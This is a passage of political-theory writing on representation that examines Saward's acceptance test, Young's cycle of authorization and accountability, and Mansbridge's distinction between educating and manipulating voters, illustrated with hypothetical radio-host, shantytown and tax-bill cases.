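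In the 2010 book, acceptance is "based around nonobjection", so silence can count as acceptance. A reasonable number of constituents must keep accepting the claim over time, and they must live in an open society. In such a society, people are free to support or criticize political figures, and they widely accept a pluralism of ideas. Saward calls the result "provisional authorization". His reliance on silence is understandable, because most claims made outside elections are never put to a vote.

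Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, sets out the conditions more fully. People must accept a claim intentionally and voluntarily, without threats or undue burdens. A democrat should also look at the wider setting and ask whether:

- people have many places and occasions to make claims and contest them
- they have equal access to the means of presenting themselves as representatives
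- different sorts of claimants make different sorts of claims
- claimants respond to objections and people are encouraged to raise them (he credits this condition, reflexivity, to Disch)
- extreme marginalization shuts any group out of both formal and informal politics.

Saward thinks acceptance must be weighed together with the conditions under which people judge a claim, and that both are matters of degree. High acceptance in a closed setting is harder to interpret than low acceptance in an open one. Where people cannot judge claims openly, he suggests favouring claimants who are working to create the missing conditions, as a second-best test. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who died for his campaign for marginalized groups, and Aung San Suu Kyi's movement against the junta in Burma. The test is reasonable, but it assesses what claimants are trying to bring about, and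 an activist who campaigns sincerely for free elections can still misdescribe the people she speaks for.

Saward would let citizens, rather than political theorists, decide which claims are good, which he calls "the democrats' way". He also draws on feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people know things from their own position in society that an outside observer does not. The theorist makes only a second-order judgment, about whether the constituents were able to judge freely. In a conference abstract, *Making representations*, Saward answers critics who want a way to tell legitimate claims from preposterous ones. He thinks they assume too easily that they can stand outside the practices that produce representation.

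He also separates democratic legitimacy from moral legitimacy, so constituents can make a claim democratically legitimate even if it serves unjust ends. In 2016 he left "no place" for independent criteria of a good representative. *Liminal representation* uses the slightly softer phrase "no necessary or decisive place".

### The circularity objection

In *Representation as Proposition*, Hayat (2019) argues that a constituency's acceptance of a claim doesn't show whether the people used their own judgment or the claimant used his power over them. Pitkin raised a similar worry long before the constructivist turn. She argued that if representation is measured by whether followers are satisfied, then representing becomes fostering belief and loyalty. She called the extreme form of this view "the fascist theory of representation".

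The argument against Saward goes like this:

1. A claim gains legitimacy when the people it describes accept it.
2. Claimants help to form the beliefs, loyalties and sense of identity that lead people to accept or reject their claims.
3. So a claimant can produce the evidence of its own legitimacy.

The conclusion requires two more assumptions. The first is that the claimant's influence is strong enough to decide whether people accept the claim, since a claimant who changes people's beliefs a little may still be rejected. The second is that acceptance counts no matter how the claimant obtained it, which Saward denies. How damaging the argument is therefore depends on how claimants influence people in particular cases.

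### A propagandist with devoted followers

Imagine a radio host who has told farmers for ten years that people in the cities despise them and that only he will defend them. Many farmers now believe him and are glad to have him speak for them. They accept him because of loyalties he helped to form.

If the government has closed every rival station, Saward can easily answer that high acceptance in a closed setting proves little. The case is harder if rival stations broadcast freely and the farmers who listen to the host never tune in to them. Nobody threatens these farmers, and they have accepted him willingly for a decade. Saward warns that a country that looks open from a distance may exclude people by class, caste or region, but nobody has excluded the farmers from anything. They have stopped listening to anyone else, partly because the host told them to.

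By Saward's test, the host seems to have a good deal of democratic legitimacy, at least among his listeners. Saward could reply that the host's intended constituency is all farmers, including those who dislike him and can object. He could add that a claim can be democratically legitimate without deserving moral approval, just as a demagogue can win a fair election.

The comparison with elections is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that we can't tell whether the farmers' choice reflects their judgment or the host's. If he has lied to them about what the cities did, other stations' freedom to correct him makes little difference to farmers who never hear the correction. The test would have to cover whether these particular farmers encounter serious objections, as well as whether their society allows such objections.

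### A celebrity whose constituency never hears him

Bono's claim to represent Africans without a voice raises a different problem. His words could hardly have shaped the loyalties of people who never heard them, so the second premise is false here and the circularity argument doesn't apply.

It is unclear what counts as acceptance. If silence is enough, millions of people accepted Bono's claim because they didn't know about it. The 2016 requirement that acceptance be intentional rules this out, since nobody can intentionally accept a claim they have never heard of. The two statements of the test are consistent only if silence counts as acceptance when people knew about the claim and could have objected without great difficulty or risk, and not otherwise. By that standard, most of Bono's constituency neither accepted nor rejected his claim.

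Bono's audience did hear him, and he could influence Western politicians and journalists. If audiences were the judges, he could win their approval and cite it as proof that he represented people in Africa. This would again be circular, because approval that his claim had helped produce would justify the claim, and the people he described would have no part in it. This gives Saward a strong reason to insist that only constituencies can legitimate a claim.

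Bono called his claim to speak for others "cheeky" but hoped they were glad of it. In *Making representations*, his commentary on Saward's book, Thompson thinks Bono should do more than hope. He should first ask whether the people could speak for themselves and, if they can't, consider helping them become able to. He should rely on speaking for them only if that is impossible, and then he should try to find out whether they are happy with how he portrays them.

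Even a clear rejection may come too late to undo a claim's effects. Zieliński (2024), in *Claims of Contemporary Political Representation Theory*, argues that speaking for people without their consent can be "symbolic violence", which they cannot cancel by rejecting the claim afterwards. They also cannot remove the claim from public life once others have heard it. "Violence" seems too strong a word for a singer's remark about poverty, but the point about timing is sound. A description of Africans as helpless could influence aid policy for years before anyone asks Africans about it.

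### The people affected and the people who authorize

The political theorist Laura Montanaro has studied self-appointed representatives, people and organizations that claim to represent others without an election. Her 2012 work, which Nuske uses to revise Saward's test, distinguishes two constituencies. The affected constituency is the people whose interests are or might be affected by collective decisions. The authorizing constituency is the people with the power to support the representative and hold it to account, typically its members, followers and donors.

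The people who support a representative can be the same people it speaks for, as in Nuske's example of a professional association for bakers that admits only bakers. The two groups can also be almost entirely separate, as when a charity raises money in London to speak for farmers in a distant drought. Donors who dislike what the charity says can stop giving, but the farmers have no donations to withhold.

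For Montanaro, a self-appointed representative has democratic legitimacy if it gives a political presence to affected people and empowers them to authorize it and hold it to account. They can do this through an organization, by joining, funding, voting or threatening to leave, or by praising or criticizing the representative in public. Anyone can in principle complain, but poor people are less able to withdraw money or membership. Those who can withdraw them may skew representation in their own favour.

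Dara Strolovitch's 2006 study illustrates the danger. She surveyed 286 national advocacy organizations in the United States that spoke for women, racial minorities and poor people. Women's groups paid more attention to issues affecting advantaged women, such as affirmative action for women with higher education, than to issues affecting women in general or disadvantaged women, such as welfare reform. In interviews, leaders tended to present the concerns of advantaged women as concerns that all women shared. The survey does not show that donors caused this, and leaders may have had other reasons. But it shows how misleading silence could be. Nuske points out that, under Saward's test, the disadvantaged women would have to notice that a group was neglecting them and object openly before anyone could call its claim illegitimate.

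Nuske also repeats the political scientist Eline Severs's criticism that Saward's test identifies who feels represented, not who is represented. Montanaro's distinction helps here, because a welfare cut affects the women who lose money whether or not they identify with an advocacy group. But Nuske holds that the claim itself identifies a constituency as affected. If claimants made the final decision about who was affected, a group could avoid answering to the women who lost money by describing welfare cuts as irrelevant to women. Somebody has to be able to check the group's description against what the cuts did.

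So Montanaro handles the case of the distant celebrity much better than Saward does, but she has no comparable answer to the propagandist. Suppose the farmers pay for the host's station and could put him off the air by withholding their money. The affected people then hold the power to authorize him, but he has still shaped how they use it.

### A movement that forms its own members

In some movements, members come to see themselves as a group by joining. The organizers shape these members at least as deeply as the radio host shapes listeners, because they teach them who they are. If this influence disqualified the members' acceptance, no new movement could ever represent anyone legitimately, since nobody could have asked the group before it existed in a form that could answer. The circularity objection is therefore too broad if it treats all influence on a constituency as a defect.

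People shaped by a claim do not always obey the person who made it. After the revolution of 1848, France's Provisional Government set up the Luxembourg Commission, an official body to represent the workers of Paris. Hayat describes this as a claim that the workers were a class that deliberated peacefully. The government hoped they would discuss social reform indoors and stay off the streets.

Organized workers had wanted a unified voice since 1830, and they used the commission they had been given as that voice. At the first session, the elected members refused to sit until the government met their demands, and the government responded with the first social legislation in modern France. The commission then began settling workplace disputes and supporting workers' associations. After it was dissolved, former delegates led attempts to build a united working-class movement.

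In this case the second premise is true, since the government's claim helped the workers act as one body, but the conclusion is false. The workers accepted that they were a class but rejected the government's idea of what that class was like. Hayat's explanation for such reversals is that any description of people is simpler than their lives, so they can criticize it by drawing on experience it leaves out. The Parisian workers had their trade traditions and earlier plans for an association. The radio host's listeners also have lives outside his broadcasts, but he has had ten years to tell them what their experiences mean.

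Objections can also come from people whom a movement describes badly. bell hooks argued that the early American feminist movement had treated white women's experience as that of American women in general. Hayat notes that black feminists who objected wanted the movement to define "women" differently, and did not reject the idea of a united women's movement. The movement's claim to speak for all women had given them grounds to hold it to account.

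### Do the conditions do all the work?

Saward needs his conditions to distinguish the Parisian workers from the isolated farmers. Acceptance over time helps distinguish them only if something the claimant doesn't control happens during that time. Residents have a good reason to stop accepting a spokesman if he promises water and none arrives. But if the radio host says that city people secretly despise farmers, another ten years may only let him keep repeating the claim.

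Rival claims are a better safeguard, because no single claimant then decides what people hear. People can compare the rivals' descriptions of them and notice what each leaves out. But the rivals also shape people's preferences, so competition doesn't reveal what anyone would have wanted if left alone. The rivals may also all leave out the same things, as many of the groups in Strolovitch's survey did, and they seldom compete on equal terms. Zieliński points out that today's claimants include professional image-makers and people with money and technology, which makes Saward's condition of equal access hard to meet.

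Acceptance still helps justify a claim to represent people. If two women compete to speak for retirees under the same open conditions and one wins far more support, the retirees' acceptance can explain why she has the better claim, since the conditions were the same for both. But only the conditions can answer the circularity objection, because acceptance that a claimant has manufactured can look exactly like acceptance that people have reached by their own judgment.

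Constituents' acceptance cannot determine whether the conditions are suitable. Suppose the host persuades his listeners that the government should close the rival stations, and they are happy when it does. If their approval could make those conditions suitable, he could persuade people to give up the means of objecting to him and then cite their silence as support. Openness must therefore be an independent standard that applies whether or not the constituents want it.

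Saward resists this conclusion. In *Liminal representation*, he says that his conditions describe democratic principles and the practices that accord with them, and are not independently derived standards. But describing a situation in which rival stations are on the air doesn't explain why the farmers' acceptance is worth more in that situation. The obvious reason is that their acceptance is then more likely to be their own judgment, which is what ought to count. Saward could reply that anyone who asks about democratic legitimacy has already accepted this. That may be so, but the standard then comes from a commitment to democracy and not from the constituents of a particular claim.

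The standard is modest in that it doesn't tell retirees or farmers what they should want, but it gives theorists more power than the phrase "second-order judgment" suggests. A theorist who decides that the farmers are too isolated to judge discounts their answer without telling them that they are wrong about the host. Louis (2012), in *La représentation, condition de la démocratie ?*, takes Saward's theory to require that politics strengthen citizens' capacity to judge and respond to claims made in their name. If that capacity is also a condition of legitimacy, somebody has to decide when the farmers have enough of it.

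Hayat proposes judging a claim less by whether people accept it than by what they can do about it. His standard, inclusiveness, requires that the represented be able to act in the wider society and to challenge what representatives say about them. He treats undisputed agreement between representatives and represented as a reason for suspicion. That goes too far as a general rule, because residents who all want clean water have no reason to quarrel with a spokesman who asks for it. Looking at what happened when somebody objected is more useful. The Luxembourg Commission's refusal to sit, and the government's response, are better evidence that the workers could judge for themselves than a quiet first session would have been.

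## Can representation be judged as a relationship over time?

The political theorist Iris Marion Young built her theory of representation around sequences of events like the one in which the government described the workers of the Luxembourg Commission and the workers then answered back. She introduced part of the theory in the essay "Deferring Group Representation" (1997) and developed it in chapter 4 of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), which appeared in Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006).

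### Speaking for people without speaking as them

Young starts with democrats who distrust representation altogether. Benjamin Barber, for example, argued that it deprives citizens of self-government, because the people who make the rules are not the people who must obey them. Young replies, drawing on the political scientist Robert Dahl, that even in an assembly of a few hundred, a few people speak and the rest listen. Direct democracy therefore often gives power to outspoken people whom nobody chose. Formal representation at least makes public who may speak for whom.

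Young thinks critics like Barber assume that a true representative would take her constituents' place and say what they would have said. Nobody can do that for thousands of people who disagree. If representation requires it, then representation is impossible, even though a large society needs it. People often object to special representation for women or ethnic minorities by arguing that no one person can speak for all women. Young answers that this is true of every constituency, and that the residents of a big-city district may have even less of a common will than the members of an ethnic group.

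She solves this by dropping the requirement. A representative speaks for her constituents but need not speak as they would, so she cannot be criticized for being a different person who thinks for herself.

Young instead describes the connection between representative and represented as *différance*, a term the French philosopher Jacques Derrida coined from a verb meaning both "to differ" and "to defer". She takes two ideas from him. The first is that things can be alike without being identical, and different without being opposites, so representative and represented can be connected but remain distinct. The second is that each moment in a relationship carries traces of earlier moments and anticipates later ones. A remark in a conversation makes sense because of what came before it, and it invites a reply. Similarly, a legislator's vote carries traces of the discussion that led to her election,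 and she casts it expecting to have to explain it at a later meeting.

Most of this account would hold without Derrida, but he gives Young a reason to stop looking for an original will of the people that the representative's later actions should all copy.

### Authorization and accountability

The cycle begins when constituents authorize someone, usually by electing her. In Young's view, a constituency is at most a potential group before this process starts. Knowing that somebody will soon act in their name gives people a reason to find one another, organize, argue about what matters and question the candidates. They seldom agree on a single instruction, but if the process works well, they produce an agenda of issues and the main points of dispute.

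The representative then has to act among other representatives. Gentile Fusillo (2023), in *Between the square and the circle*, describes her as moving repeatedly between the square, where she meets her constituents, and the circle, where she meets the representatives of other constituencies. The square can be a party branch or a conference call. Young wants her to listen in the circle and be willing to change her mind. She will face questions there that her constituents never discussed, so she must use her own judgment, while remembering their discussion and expecting to answer for what she does.

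Finally, constituents call her to account. She has to report what she did and "persuade them of the rightness of her judgment" (Young's chapter, quoted in Cohen 2022, *The inter-est between us*). By now constituents know things they could not have known when they chose her, such as what other groups asked for and what the final proposal looked like. They may revise their views and take the revised views into the next authorization. In the principal–agent model, by contrast, voters judge the representative by the preferences they started with.

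Young judges representation as better or worse depending on how well the connection between representative and constituents lasts through this cycle. The main danger is that constituents lose touch with their representative. They then stop believing that they have any influence and withdraw from politics, and the representative becomes an agent of the elite. Connections among constituents also matter, because constituents need to discuss with one another what their representative has done.

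### Why accountability is the weaker half

Young thinks accountability is weaker than authorization in most existing democracies, because the next election is often the only way to enforce it. Voters have to use that election both to judge their current representative and to choose the next one. A voter may be furious about her representative's record but like the rival even less, and her one vote can't express both opinions.

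Young therefore proposes ways to hold representatives accountable between elections. Official methods could include oversight councils, commissions that study how a policy is working, and regular hearings with citizen participation. Independent associations would add their own questions, praise and criticism.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as giving an account of what you did and why from accountability as facing a penalty for doing wrong. She calls the first kind deliberative when both sides ask and answer questions. Mansbridge thinks accountability can rely mainly on explanation, with sanctions playing a minor role, if constituents have chosen someone who already shares their aims. Young's hearings would mostly provide explanation, so a representative who doesn't share those aims could attend one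 without changing anything afterward.

*Constituency Juries* (2025) proposes that about 50 randomly selected constituents deliberate among themselves for a week and then question their representative every month. They could censure her or trigger a recall election. Service would be compulsory and last three months. Ségolène Royal appeared to suggest something similar in 2006 while seeking the Socialist nomination for the French presidency. One poll found 59% of the public in favour and 34% opposed. But politicians from several parties were outraged, one of them invoking Pol Pot and Mao, and she withdrew the idea within a week.

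Some theorists think citizens of a large democracy cannot hold representatives directly to account, because it would take too much monitoring. A jury partly avoids this problem because it requires a lot of work from only a few people at a time. But Young wrote that randomly selected deliberative panels do not represent anyone politically, since they have no active connection with a constituency. Unless the other constituents follow and discuss the jury's sessions, the representative will be well connected only to the 50 jurors.

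### Interests, opinions and perspectives

Young also thinks people are better represented when they have several representatives for different aspects of their lives. She distinguishes three things that someone can represent:

- An **interest** is what a person or organization needs to achieve its ends, such as money or political influence.
- An **opinion** is a principle, value or priority that guides someone's judgment about which ends and policies to pursue. Political parties are the usual way to represent opinions.
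- A **social perspective** is what people tend to notice, ask and take for granted because of their position in society. It gives them a starting point for discussion and leaves the conclusion open.

Her example of a perspective is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a weekly newspaper that African Americans read in Pittsburgh and well beyond. Its opinion pages ranged from right-wing libertarianism to socialism, and from economic separatism to liberal integration. Yet its choice of stories and the questions it raised about national events expressed a recognizably African American perspective.

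A perspective can also change what a legislature discusses. In 1992 several women who had worked for US senator Robert Packwood accused him of sexual harassment, but many of his colleagues were reluctant to hold hearings. Women from both houses of Congress called a press conference to demand an investigation. They had different interests and political values and disagreed about whether Packwood was guilty, but they agreed that the accusations were serious, which many of the men did not at first seem to understand.

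This distinction allows Young to defend special representation for disadvantaged groups without claiming that all their members want the same thing. In the preceding chapter, *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she argues that groups "do not have identities as such", and that individuals construct their own identities from their positions in society. An outsider can therefore sometimes represent a group's perspective. Her example is an Asian American man who grew up in a mostly African American neighbourhood and now works in one. She also prefers that a small committee represent women, rather than one woman, because a committee can include some of the differences among them. She treats reserved seats in parliament as a temporary last resort, because they can freeze a group's identity and make its voters passive.

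*Representing groups, deconstructing identities*, an article on feminist arguments for group representation, finds Young's approach the most satisfying on identity but the least likely to support group representation, perhaps for that reason. The worry is fair, because if women can share a perspective and disagree about everything that follows from it, they will find it hard to show that a representative has neglected it. The political theorist Melissa Williams doubts that perspectives and interests can be separated so neatly, since a shared perspective limits how people can interpret their interests. Young accepts that a shared perspective helps people work out their interests, but insists that people in similar positions often discover that their interests differ.

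### Two cycles in a shantytown

Suppose the residents of Laclau's shantytown can now elect a city councillor.

At meetings before the election, residents decide to put water before schools, and most of the speakers want a pipe to every house. They elect a councillor who promises to push for the pipes. On the council she learns that these would use up the whole budget while a neighbouring settlement has no water. She votes for street taps in both places and goes back to explain. Some residents are angry, but others hadn't known about the neighbours and decide that she was right. Several women then point out that they fetch the water, and that nobody at the earlier meetings had asked how far they would have to carry it.

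By the second election, most residents in both settlements want taps within a few minutes' walk, which nobody had asked for at the first election. They re-elect the councillor, who gets the extra taps but agrees to a charge for the water without consulting anyone. At the next hearing she argues that the city would have refused otherwise. The residents don't believe her, and at the third election they choose someone else.

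Young would not object to the first vote, even though the councillor broke her promise and then helped to change her constituents' minds. The councillor had learned something they didn't know, and she returned to defend her decision. The majority for shared taps formed during the process. The women raised a question that the others had missed, and their perspective alone did not determine where the taps should go. The water charge is more doubtful, but residents could hear the councillor's reasons, reject them and replace her.

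Suppose the councillor never comes back after the first vote. She stops holding meetings, sends out a leaflet with a photograph of a tap, and wins re-election because nobody organizes against her. The residents may like the taps just as much, so she could get the same congruence score in a poll as the councillor who returned. Young would still consider her a worse representative, because residents never get to question her decision together and the women's complaint about distance never reaches her.

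### When the representative has shaped her judges

The first councillor told residents that pipes would use up the whole budget, and many of them accepted her vote for that reason. When they later hold her to account, they rely partly on what she taught them.

Residents can still see whether their taps work, whatever their representative has persuaded them to believe. They can also compare what she does with the arguments she used on them. If she persuaded them that people without water should come first, she will find it hard to defend spending the next budget on a car park. And if they have several representatives, as Young recommends, a women's association or a rival party may tell them something different about the budget.

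These checks are much weaker against the radio host who told farmers that city people secretly despise them. If connection with constituents were the only standard, he would be a model representative, because he could take his listeners' calls every day, explain himself at length and remember what they said last year.

Young partly answers this, because she also asks whether authorization and accountability are independent and whether they draw constituents into active, inclusive public debate. A phone-in that the host controls is not independent of him. But she doesn't explain what independence requires when the farmers run the meeting themselves and arrive with beliefs he gave them. A constituency jury of fifty of his listeners could deliberate for a week without him and still rely on those beliefs.

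Cohen objects that people can say "not in my name" only after a representative has given that name a meaning. He argues that Young avoids this problem by assuming that social structures such as class and gender already give groups their interests, which representation then reveals. Marx thought of French peasants similarly, as a class whose members didn't recognize their common interests. On Cohen's reading, constituents can take part in the process, but they can't redefine the group or the interests on which the representative bases her claim.

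Young writes about structural conflicts of interest in her preceding chapter, which gives Cohen some support. But in chapter 4 she denies that anyone can simply infer a group's interests from its perspective, so a spokeswoman could not cite women's social position as proof of what they want. Cohen's point about who belongs to the constituency is harder to answer. If the councillor holds hearings only for people she counts as residents, newcomers at the edge of the shantytown are not invited to complain that she left them out.

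*Constituency Deliberation* (James 2015) uses the term "constituency paradox" for the demand that representatives respond to interests they helped to create. James thinks researchers cannot tell empirically whether a representative has educated her constituents or manipulated them, so he proposes reforms that give constituents room to respond to what representatives claim about their interests. This is close to Young's approach and sensible if James is right about the evidence. But if the councillor lied about the budget, her constituents have a complaint against her even if she attended every hearing.

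## When does influencing voters educate them, and when does it manipulate them?

A councillor can change residents' minds by telling them the truth about the water budget or by lying about it. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, argues that supporters of democracy need to tell these two kinds of influence apart. She comes to this problem by asking which election representatives have in mind when they act.

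### The last election and the next one

Suppose voters elect a legislator at Time 1, she governs at Time 2, and they vote again at Time 3. In promissory representation, the traditional form, she makes promises at Time 1 and then has a duty to keep them. Mansbridge writes this as

V(T1) → R(T2)

where V stands for the voters, R for the representative, and the arrow for power. Voters at the first election try to control what the representative does afterwards. George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 not to raise taxes and agreed to raise them in 1990. By the promissory standard he failed his voters, even if the increase was good policy.

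In anticipatory representation, the legislator acts on what she expects voters to want at the next election:

R(T2) ← V(T3)

Future voters influence a representative only through her present beliefs about them, so the influence doesn't run backwards in time, though it seems to. She may get those beliefs from polls, letters or a hunch, and she may be wrong.

Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, explain the difference between promissory and anticipatory representation in principal-agent terms. In promissory representation, voters control the agent mainly before they hire her, for example by comparing candidates and their programmes. In anticipatory representation, they control her mainly afterwards, by judging her record and deciding whether to keep her. Most real relationships mix the two.

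A promise gives the legislator little reason to change what voters want, because its content is fixed at Time 1. She might persuade them to forgive her for breaking it, but she would still have broken it. If she is thinking about Time 3, however, only their opinion on that day can hurt her. She can either do what she predicts they will want or persuade them to want what she has done. She also has time to persuade them, since a member of the US House has two years between elections and a senator has six.

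Andeweg and Thomassen distinguish two kinds of representation. In one, politicians nervously watch public opinion and follow it, which assumes that voters form their preferences independently of politicians. In the other, a politician promotes policies that voters don't yet want but that she thinks they will appreciate once they have them. In that case, politicians may shape voters' preferences.

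The same article reports that in 2001 researchers asked Dutch members of parliament whether it mattered more to translate citizens' views into policy as accurately as possible or to seek support for their own party's views. Of the 126 who chose, 67% said seeking support. In a 2003 survey, only 24% of Dutch voters chose that answer. These are mostly opinions about what politicians ought to do, so they don't show how often the members tried to change anyone's mind or whether they succeeded. But most of the members evidently saw no conflict between representing voters and trying to persuade them.

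Mansbridge describes two further forms. In gyroscopic representation, voters choose someone whose own principles already lead her to act as they would like, and leave her to follow them. In surrogate representation, a legislator speaks for people outside her district, as when a gay congressman speaks for gay people across the country.

### Education, manipulation and interests

According to Mansbridge, none of the three newer forms meets the standard of accountability that theorists developed for promissory representation. An anticipatory representative tries to satisfy voters as they will be several years later, so it makes little sense to judge her by whether she kept her promises. Mansbridge therefore focuses instead on how well representatives and voters communicate between elections. If voters have changed their minds by Time 3, she asks whether someone educated or manipulated them.

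She defines education as influence through arguments on the merits that leaves people with a better understanding of their interests. Manipulation leads them, by deception or other means, to a choice that goes against those interests.

The distinction depends on what "interests" means. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge means people's enlightened interests, which require full information, including information about the other people involved. These interests need not be selfish, because someone who learns how a policy affects her neighbours may come to prefer a different policy for their sake. Mansbridge does not expect full information to make everyone agree, because good deliberation sometimes reveals that people's interests conflict. They then have to negotiate or vote.

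Her criteria are also systemic. They apply both to a single representative and her district and to the whole network of politicians, parties, journalists and organizations that voters learn from. This matters when one politician tells only part of the truth.

### Four leaflets about a tax bill

Suppose a state legislator votes for a bill that cuts income tax. Each household in the richest tenth will save $6,000 a year and every other household will save $300. The state will pay for this by ending its subsidy for evening buses. At the time of the vote, 40% of her district supports the bill. Before the next election she considers four leaflets:

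- The complete leaflet gives both savings, says that the evening buses will lose their subsidy, and sets out her reasons for the bill and her opponents' reasons against it.
- The selective leaflet says only that nine households in ten will save $300 a year.
- The emotional leaflet contains everything in the complete one, but it opens with a photograph of a nurse who works nights and can't afford to repair her car.
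- The false leaflet says that no bus service will lose money.

By Mansbridge's standard, the complete leaflet educates its readers whatever they then decide, even if bus passengers learn what they are about to lose and support falls to 35%. The legislator may disagree, and the next election gives her a good reason not to distribute it.

The selective leaflet is harder to classify because its effect depends on who reads it. A couple with two cars might support the bill just as firmly if they knew about the buses, but their neighbours, whose son comes home from college on the evening bus, might not. The same true sentence then helps the couple but misleads the neighbours. If an opponent sends both households a leaflet about the buses, they may end up well informed even though each leaflet left something out. The legislator's omission does much more damage when no opponent can afford to send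 one. Mansbridge therefore has good reason to judge the whole system, since every leaflet has to omit something and few people would read one that explained every clause of a tax bill.

The photograph of the nurse is not manipulative just because it appeals to emotion. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* treats emotion as a normal part of deliberation and judges it by whether it helps people find a common good or see clearly where they disagree. A rich reader who would hardly notice $300 may learn from the photograph what it means to someone else. But the photograph also makes the bill look as though it is mainly for people like the nurse, when about 69% of the money goes to the richest tenth. She may also need the evening bus to get to work. A reader who studies the figures can find out where the money goes, but not whether she needs the bus, and many readers will look only at the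 picture.

The false leaflet seems to be plain manipulation if the legislator knows it is false. If she believes it, she has made a mistake, though her voters are just as badly informed. The couple with two cars would have supported the bill anyway, so the lie doesn't lead them to a choice against their interests. If manipulation always had to harm someone's interests, she would have manipulated the neighbours but not the couple, although she told both the same lie. It makes more sense to count deliberate deception as manipulation whatever choice it produces. But then we are judging her honesty, which we can do without knowing anyone's interests.

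### Disch's objections

In her 2011 article, Disch raises two objections to Mansbridge's standard. The first is that what counts as a person's interest is open to dispute, as Mansbridge herself concedes, so we can't use interests to settle whether a politician educated people or manipulated them.

The tax bill shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose everyone in the district has read and understood the complete leaflet. Some people think a household's interest is the money it keeps, while others think everyone has an interest in living somewhere a nurse can get to work at night. No further fact about taxes or buses will settle this. When the legislator persuades a voter to care more about the $300, her supporters will say she has helped him see his interests, and her opponents will say she has talked him out of them. Anyone who decides between them has to take a position on what matters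 in life, which is much of what the district was already arguing about.

Full information doesn't remove the problem, because people weigh the same facts differently depending on how others present them, and someone has to present them.

Disch also objects to the idea that influence is legitimate only when it works through arguments on the merits. Politicians also persuade people by appealing to their existing beliefs. The legislator might choose her argument to suit her audience, telling small-business owners that the state takes too much from people who work hard, and a church congregation that families should decide how to use what they earn. Disch thinks such persuasion is unavoidable, since people form preferences by connecting a new proposal with things they already care about. She also thinks it is often desirable. Reformers win support by showing people that a principle they already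 hold requires something they had not considered. If nobody did this, many people would see no reason to take part in politics.

By itself, that objection seems less damaging than the one about interests. Mansbridge allows for emotion, and she could accept that a speaker should choose arguments her listeners will care about, as long as she doesn't mislead them about the bill. But Mansbridge would still need a way to tell whether an appeal to existing beliefs helps people understand their interests or exploits them. The radio host in the earlier example also appealed to what farmers already believed. If Mansbridge distinguishes him from a reformer by asking which of them served the farmers' real interests, she faces the dispute about interests again.

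### What a disputed line can still do

Mansbridge can reply that people can use a distinction without agreeing on exactly where to draw it. Lenders and borrowers disagree about how high an interest rate has to be before it is extortionate, but few would defend 1,000% a year. Likewise, people with different ideas about interests can condemn the lie about the buses. The neighbours need to know if the bus will run, whether they care most about money, their son or the nurse, so the legislator could hardly defend the lie to them by saying that interests are contested.

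The reply works, but it leaves a narrower standard than it may seem to. The standard rules out lies, forged documents and the deliberate concealment of something that almost everyone would want to know, but most political persuasion is more like the selective leaflet or the photograph. A careful politician can meet the standard by never saying anything false, while testing phrases in polls to find the true ones that sell a policy she has already chosen. Jacobs and Shapiro call this practice crafted talk. The standard also misses some false claims because nobody can check them. A bus timetable can prove the legislator wrong about the buses, but no similar record can test the host's claim that city people secretly despise farmers.

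The clear cases are also clear mainly because they involve deceit, which people can recognize without a theory of interests. So Disch's objections leave us with something closer to a rule against deceiving voters than a general test of whether they have been educated. That rule is useful, and it is enough to criticize the lying councillor. Disch relies instead on reflexivity, which concerns how a whole system of representation handles objections.

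### Recursive representation

Mansbridge later put more weight on whether constituents can influence the representative in return. In an interview in Democratic Audit's *Lend us your ears* (2017), she said that what people call two-way communication is usually two separate one-way communications. The legislator sends out a leaflet and voters send in emails, but neither has to answer the other.

Mansbridge's alternative is recursive communication, and a political system that achieved it would have recursive representation. *Listening to One's Constituents?* (Mansbridge 2017) says that a representative should listen, hear what people are saying, respond either by changing or by explaining why not, and then listen again. Constituents, in turn, consider the representative's answer, perhaps revise their views, and reply.

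For the tax bill, this might begin when the college student's parents ask how he will get home. The legislator could propose keeping the subsidy on two routes, or explain why she thinks the money does more good as a tax cut. Either way, she would go back to hear what they thought of her answer. If they said the last train leaves before his class ends, she would have to respond to that too.

This goes further than a representative explaining herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge uses the term "narrative accountability" for explanations that run only from the representative to the people. Her example is US Supreme Court opinions, in which the judges give reasons at length but don't wait for the public to respond. All four leaflets, including the complete one, are also one-way.

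Recursive communication partly answers the objection about interests, because no umpire has to know in advance what the parents would want with full information. The parents can say what the leaflet left out and why it matters to them. Researchers can also observe whether anything constituents said ever changed the legislator's policy or her reasons. But she is allowed to reject what they say if she explains why, and a skilled politician could do that every time. If she never changed anything after a hundred conversations, we would have grounds for suspicion, but not proof, since she might have been right. The parents also cannot challenge a lie about the buses unless they learn from someone else that it is a lie.

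The ideal would also take a great deal of time. An average US House district has roughly 760,000 residents. A member who held a real conversation with 50 different people every day of a two-year term would reach 36,500, or about 5%. At present, rich and active donors have the best access to such conversations, so a legislator could practise recursive communication conscientiously and still understand donors better than bus passengers.

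Mansbridge is even more pessimistic in a lecture reported in LSE's *Recursive communication on mitigating todays crisis of legitimacy* (2017), saying that recursive communication does not exist in government today and that nobody even treats it as a goal. Smith, in *Recursive Representation and Democratic Innovation*, finds plenty of evidence that well-designed forums can empower citizens, but he thinks the weak point is getting representatives to do their part. This is to be expected, because a legislator who has to face voters at Time 3 gains more from persuading them than from letting them persuade her.

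When asked at the lecture about the media and political parties, Mansbridge said that they probably don't fit neatly into the recursive model. But she regards criticism as important, and recursive communication as one element in a larger system. The college student's parents need that larger system because they may never think to ask their legislator about the evening bus unless a reporter or a rival candidate has told them that the bill will end its subsidy.

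## Do politicians follow opinion or craft their words to change it?

Suppose the legislator with the tax bill hires a pollster before she prints any leaflets. He finds that only 40% of her district supports the bill, but 70% agree that "people should keep more of what they earn". She could change the bill to win more support, perhaps by saving the evening buses, or she could leave it alone and print the popular phrase on every leaflet.

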